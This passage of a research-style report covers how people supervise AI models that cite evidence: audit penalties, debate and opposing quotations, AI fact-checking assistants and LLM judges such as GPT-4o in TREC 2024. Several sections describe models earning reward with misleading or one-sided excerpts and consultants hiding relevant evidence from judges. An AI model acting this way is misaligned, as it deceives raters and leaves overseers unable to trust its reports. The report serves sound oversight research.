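An audit tells the developer how often the other ratings are wrong, but not which ones. Penalties for failed audits could still discourage misleading excerpts during training. If a misleading excerpt gains a reward of $b$, auditors check a fraction $\lambda$ of answers and detect a fraction $d$ of the misleading ones they check, the penalty $c$ has to satisfy

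$$\lambda d c > b.$$

If 5% of answers are audited and audits detect 80% of the problems, the penalty must be more than 25 times the gain. Large, rare penalties make training noisy. They also have to be applied directly to the audited answers or used to train a reward model that receives the page. A reward model that receives only excerpts could at most learn that certain kinds of quotation often fail audits.

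### Letting an opponent quote against the claim

Even a rater who reads the whole page won't see a contrary study published elsewhere. Menick and colleagues propose adding a second agent that looks for quotations against the claim. When the first agent quotes the sentence about 40 minutes of extra sleep, the second could quote the next sentence, and the rater would compare the two. If the second agent can search other pages, it might also find a failed replication. Menick and colleagues did not test this in GopherCite.

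Menick and colleagues suggest that the opponent could also help with negative claims. For instance, a rater could accept that no US president was ever an AI researcher if the opponent fails to find one who was. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the opponent searched. The researchers expect claims about statistics to need a stronger procedure.

The proposal is a form of debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise systems with more knowledge than their judges. It should favour honest answers as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie. A second quotation that reverses the first is an easy and convincing refutation, but an opponent rewarded for defeating claims will also look for quotations that make true claims seem doubtful, which could raise the missed-support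 rate.

Another part of Perez and colleagues' study shows why one-sided quotations are a problem. People saw a question, its possible answers and one sentence that software had chosen to support a particular answer, which was often wrong. The basic version of the software chose the sentence $e$ from the text $S$ that made a question-answering model most confident in its assigned answer $i$:

$$e = \underset{s \in S}{\arg\max}\; p(i \mid s, \text{question}).$$

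A second version learned to predict how a sentence would affect the model's confidence. When people saw a sentence that the best variant of this version had selected from the exam articles, they chose the assigned answer 74.6% of the time if it was right, compared with 52.5% when they saw no text. If it was wrong, they chose it 31.1% of the time, compared with 15.8% with no text. A single genuine sentence therefore nearly doubled how often people chose a particular wrong answer, even though the software was trained on a model's confidence rather than people's. When people had selected the sentences for wrong answers, the rate was about the same, at 30.4%.

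The sentences helped right answers more than wrong ones. This is an encouraging sign for showing raters opposing quotations, because it suggests that when each side presents its best evidence, the right side will usually have the stronger case.

### Two studies in which arguments did not help

Parrish and colleagues tested opposing quotations with and without arguments. They hired 14 experienced writers, who read stories of about 5,000 words and defended either a right or a wrong answer to questions about the stories. Each writer could use up to 500 characters of argument and one to three quotations, and earned a bonus when judges chose the answer they had defended. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story. Some also saw the quotations for both answers, and others saw both the quotations and the arguments.

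Parrish and colleagues published the accuracy figures separately for three groups of questions, which differ in how the researchers had picked the wrong answer.

| What judges saw | Accuracy across the three groups |
|---|---|
| Story only | 62.5–70.2% |
| Story and opposing quotations | 72.3–74.0% |
| Story, opposing quotations and arguments | 67.7–71.7% |

Judges would have scored 50% by guessing. Quotations raised their accuracy by about four to ten points. Adding arguments didn't help further, and all three groups did slightly worse with them than with quotations alone. The quotations may have helped partly by showing judges where to look in a story too long to read in 90 seconds. A link that scrolls to the quotation on a long web page could help in the same way.

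The amount of evidence also swayed judges. Each additional quotation for an answer made them 2.8 percentage points more likely to choose it when they saw only quotations, and 4.2 points more likely when they also saw arguments. A developer who uses opposing quotations should therefore give both sides the same number, or at least the same space.

The arguments in this study did not respond to each other, so no one replied directly to a writer who misrepresented the story. In a second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), the researchers hired writers to produce counter-arguments, each with its own quotations. They selected the best 16 of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement.

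After seeing the counter-arguments, judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, abstaining on the rest. Judges who saw quotations but no arguments were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When the researchers gave judges stronger reasons to abstain if unsure, the two groups made almost the same number of mistakes. None of the differences in accuracy between the groups was statistically significant. Because every judge in this study had quotations, the results count against showing the arguments but not against showing opposing quotations.

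### When debate did help

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges could not read the story and saw only what the debaters wrote and quoted. On each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations. Software highlighted the quotations, so judges knew they were exact. Together, the two debaters could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story in one round.

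After each round, the judge could ask questions, end the debate or pay a small penalty to continue. With $p$ for the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and $t$ for the number of times they continued, the judge's score was

$$\log_2 p - 0.05t.$$

A judge who was 90% confident lost about 0.15 points if right and 3.3 if wrong, so another round was usually worth the 0.05-point penalty if it was likely to settle a real doubt.

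Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a judge questions one expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. The expert had twice as much space as each debater, so the total was the same. Judges were right 84% of the time in debates and 74% of the time in consultancies. Debates were also about a third shorter and used 39% less quoted text, so adding an opponent doesn't have to give judges more to read.

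Consultancy resembles GopherCite's rating task, where one model chooses the evidence for its own answer. About 52% of judges' errors in consultancy occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In debate, 46% of errors involved an honest debater who missed an important argument or piece of evidence. This suggests the main weakness of opposing quotations is that the opponent may overlook the qualification, which leaves the rater no better informed.

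The results are compatible with the earlier null findings because the baselines differ. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with opposing quotations that had no arguments attached, while Michael and colleagues compared it with a single expert (consultancy). Michael and colleagues also used experienced debaters and let judges ask questions. They didn't test debate without exact quotations, so their study can't show how much the quotations contributed. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate and consultancy did equally well, which the researchers think may reflect GPT-4's limited skill at both arguing and deceiving.

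In later experiments with language models, judges were generally more accurate with debate than with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that two 2024 studies, one by Khan and colleagues and one by Kenton and colleagues, also found judges less accurate under consultancy when the consultant was wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. One-sided evidence would therefore be a greater problem with a more persuasive model.

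*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) helps explain where the benefit comes from. It includes a "double consultancy", in which the judge hears a separate consultant for each answer but the consultants don't respond to each other.

| What the judge saw | Correct on easy questions | Correct on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
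| Two consultants for opposing answers | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Judges were nine points more accurate with debate than with a single consultant, on both easy and hard questions. Hearing both sides accounted for nearly all of that gain on easy questions and more than half of it on hard ones. Judges were about as accurate after one turn of debate as after two. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit by showing raters one set of quotations for the claim and one against it, without running a long debate.

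Those judges were language models, which may use arguments differently from people. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate corrected the judgements of people but not of weaker AI judges. The experiment measured each judge's accuracy before the debate, so changes of mind can be separated from prior knowledge. Developers who plan to use human raters should give more weight to experiments with human judges.

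### Help from an AI assistant

An AI assistant can help raters who lack time or expertise by finding and explaining evidence. But Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, in which case the human check would add nothing.

A later study from the company tested how much the assistant should show raters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, collected 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and had skilled raters label each one accurate or inaccurate. They then built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects exact quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. It does this 50 times for each sentence and uses the most common verdict. Its confidence score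 is the share of usable runs that gave that verdict.

The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, while individual raters working without it were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority votes. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest gives

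$$87.7\% + \frac{280}{1918}\,(71.3\% - 60.5\%) \approx 89.3\%.$$

People therefore improved the result even though they were less accurate overall, because they did better where the fact-checker was unsure.

Jain and colleagues then used those 280 difficult sentences to test what the assistant should show people. Each group of raters saw a different part of the assistant's output, and the researchers compared each group's accuracy with that of raters who had no help.

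| What the assistant showed | When its verdict was right | When its verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Search results and selected quotations | Helped | No clear effect |
| Quotations and reasoning | Helped | No clear effect |
| Verdict only | Helped | No clear effect |
| Verdict and confidence | Helped | Harmed |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Helped | Harmed |
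| Two opposing cases | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Showing search results and quotations was the only approach that significantly improved raters' overall accuracy, from 69.3% without help to 73.3%. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the hidden verdict was right, and from 61.5% to 64.0% when it was wrong. Those separate figures imply an overall rate of about 67% without help, not the published 69.3%, so the size of the improvement is slightly uncertain.

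Full explanations with a verdict produced the most accurate ratings (84–86%) when the assistant was right, but did the most harm when it was wrong. The interface had warned raters that the summary, evidence and verdict could all be misleading, but the warning alone did not prevent over-reliance.

The opposing cases did not help. This does not necessarily contradict the debate experiments, because the fact-checker had not learned to argue both sides, and this version gave raters twice as much text as the next longest. Jain and colleagues suspect that some raters ignored it. Opposing quotations without full explanations would have been much shorter.

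When several raters judged each difficult sentence using quotations, their majority verdict was right 84.5% of the time. Combining these verdicts with the fact-checker's brought accuracy on the full set to 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because earlier participants could return. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, so the combined figures may be slightly too high.

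The assistance stopped helping once raters had more practice. In a final round, raters working alone were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer made a clear difference on the difficult sentences, and showing raters the assistant's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. A developer would therefore need to retest the assistant as its raters improve.

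This study measured whether people could tell if a sentence was true, not if a cited page supported it. The same approach could work for citations if the assistant searched the cited page for the passages most relevant to the claim and showed them without a verdict. These must include any passages that weaken the claim, since showing only supporting quotations would reproduce GopherCite's problem.

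### Automated judges and the TREC results

A language model can also replace the rater and judge every citation instead of a sample. Researchers usually validate such a judge by comparing its labels with people's. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* compared GPT-4o's labels with those of human judges trained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, using answers from 45 systems to questions on 36 topics.

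To limit costs, judges assessed only the first passage that each sentence cited. On 22 topics, people labelled 6,742 sentences as having full, partial or no support, without seeing GPT-4o's labels. They agreed with the model 56% of the time. On the other 14 topics, people saw GPT-4o's label first and could change it, and agreement was 72%.

Agreement, corrected for chance using the published counts of each label, was a kappa of about 0.33 when people judged from scratch and 0.57 when they edited the model's labels. The labels may have helped people correct slips, or people may have deferred to them. The topics also differed, so the comparison doesn't show why agreement rose. But the results from Jain and colleagues are a reason not to treat agreement with a displayed label as independent confirmation.

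GPT-4o was more lenient than people judging from scratch. It labelled 18% of the sentences "no support", while they labelled 35% that way. In about 15% of cases, GPT-4o's label was "partial support" and the person's was "no support". The two still ranked the systems similarly, because a judge that is equally lenient towards every system can put them in the right order. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly, was above 0.79, which corresponds to ordering about nine in ten pairs of systems the same way. A developer could therefore use such a judge to compare systems, but with less confidence in its label for a particular citation.

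The human labels were also unreliable. Another person re-examined 537 cases in which GPT-4o and the original judge disagreed. For cases from the first group of topics, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original judge 31%. Some original judges had missed supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage, and some had apparently relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence or gave partial credit to a passage that merely had a similar theme.

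A second language model, Llama 3.1, sided with GPT-4o more strongly than the independent person did. That is weak evidence that GPT-4o was right, because language models may share a tendency to give partial credit. A developer who uses one model to check another can mistake a shared bias for accuracy.

Even perfect agreement in this test would not show that the judge can assess a whole page. The passages came from software that cut pages into overlapping blocks of ten sentences, and both the person and GPT-4o saw only one block. If the block left out the sentence about age in the sleep example, both might reasonably choose "full support" even though the page undermines the claim. With $H$ for the person's label, $M$ for the model's and $e$ for the passage, the test measures

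$$P\big(H(e) = M(e)\big).$$

The rest of the page doesn't appear in this expression, so changing it can't change the result. To validate a judge that reads pages, researchers have to compare its labels with labels from people who have read the same pages carefully.

Tests of a model judge also need enough cases in which the excerpt and the page give different impressions. If missing context changes the correct label for 3% of claims, a judge that gets all of those wrong and everything else right will still agree with careful page readers 97% of the time. Researchers could find more of these cases by having the model judge each claim once from the excerpt and once from the page, then asking people to read the pages where its labels differ. People would also need to read a random sample of the other pages, since a model that overlooks a qualification on the page may give the same wrong label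 both times.
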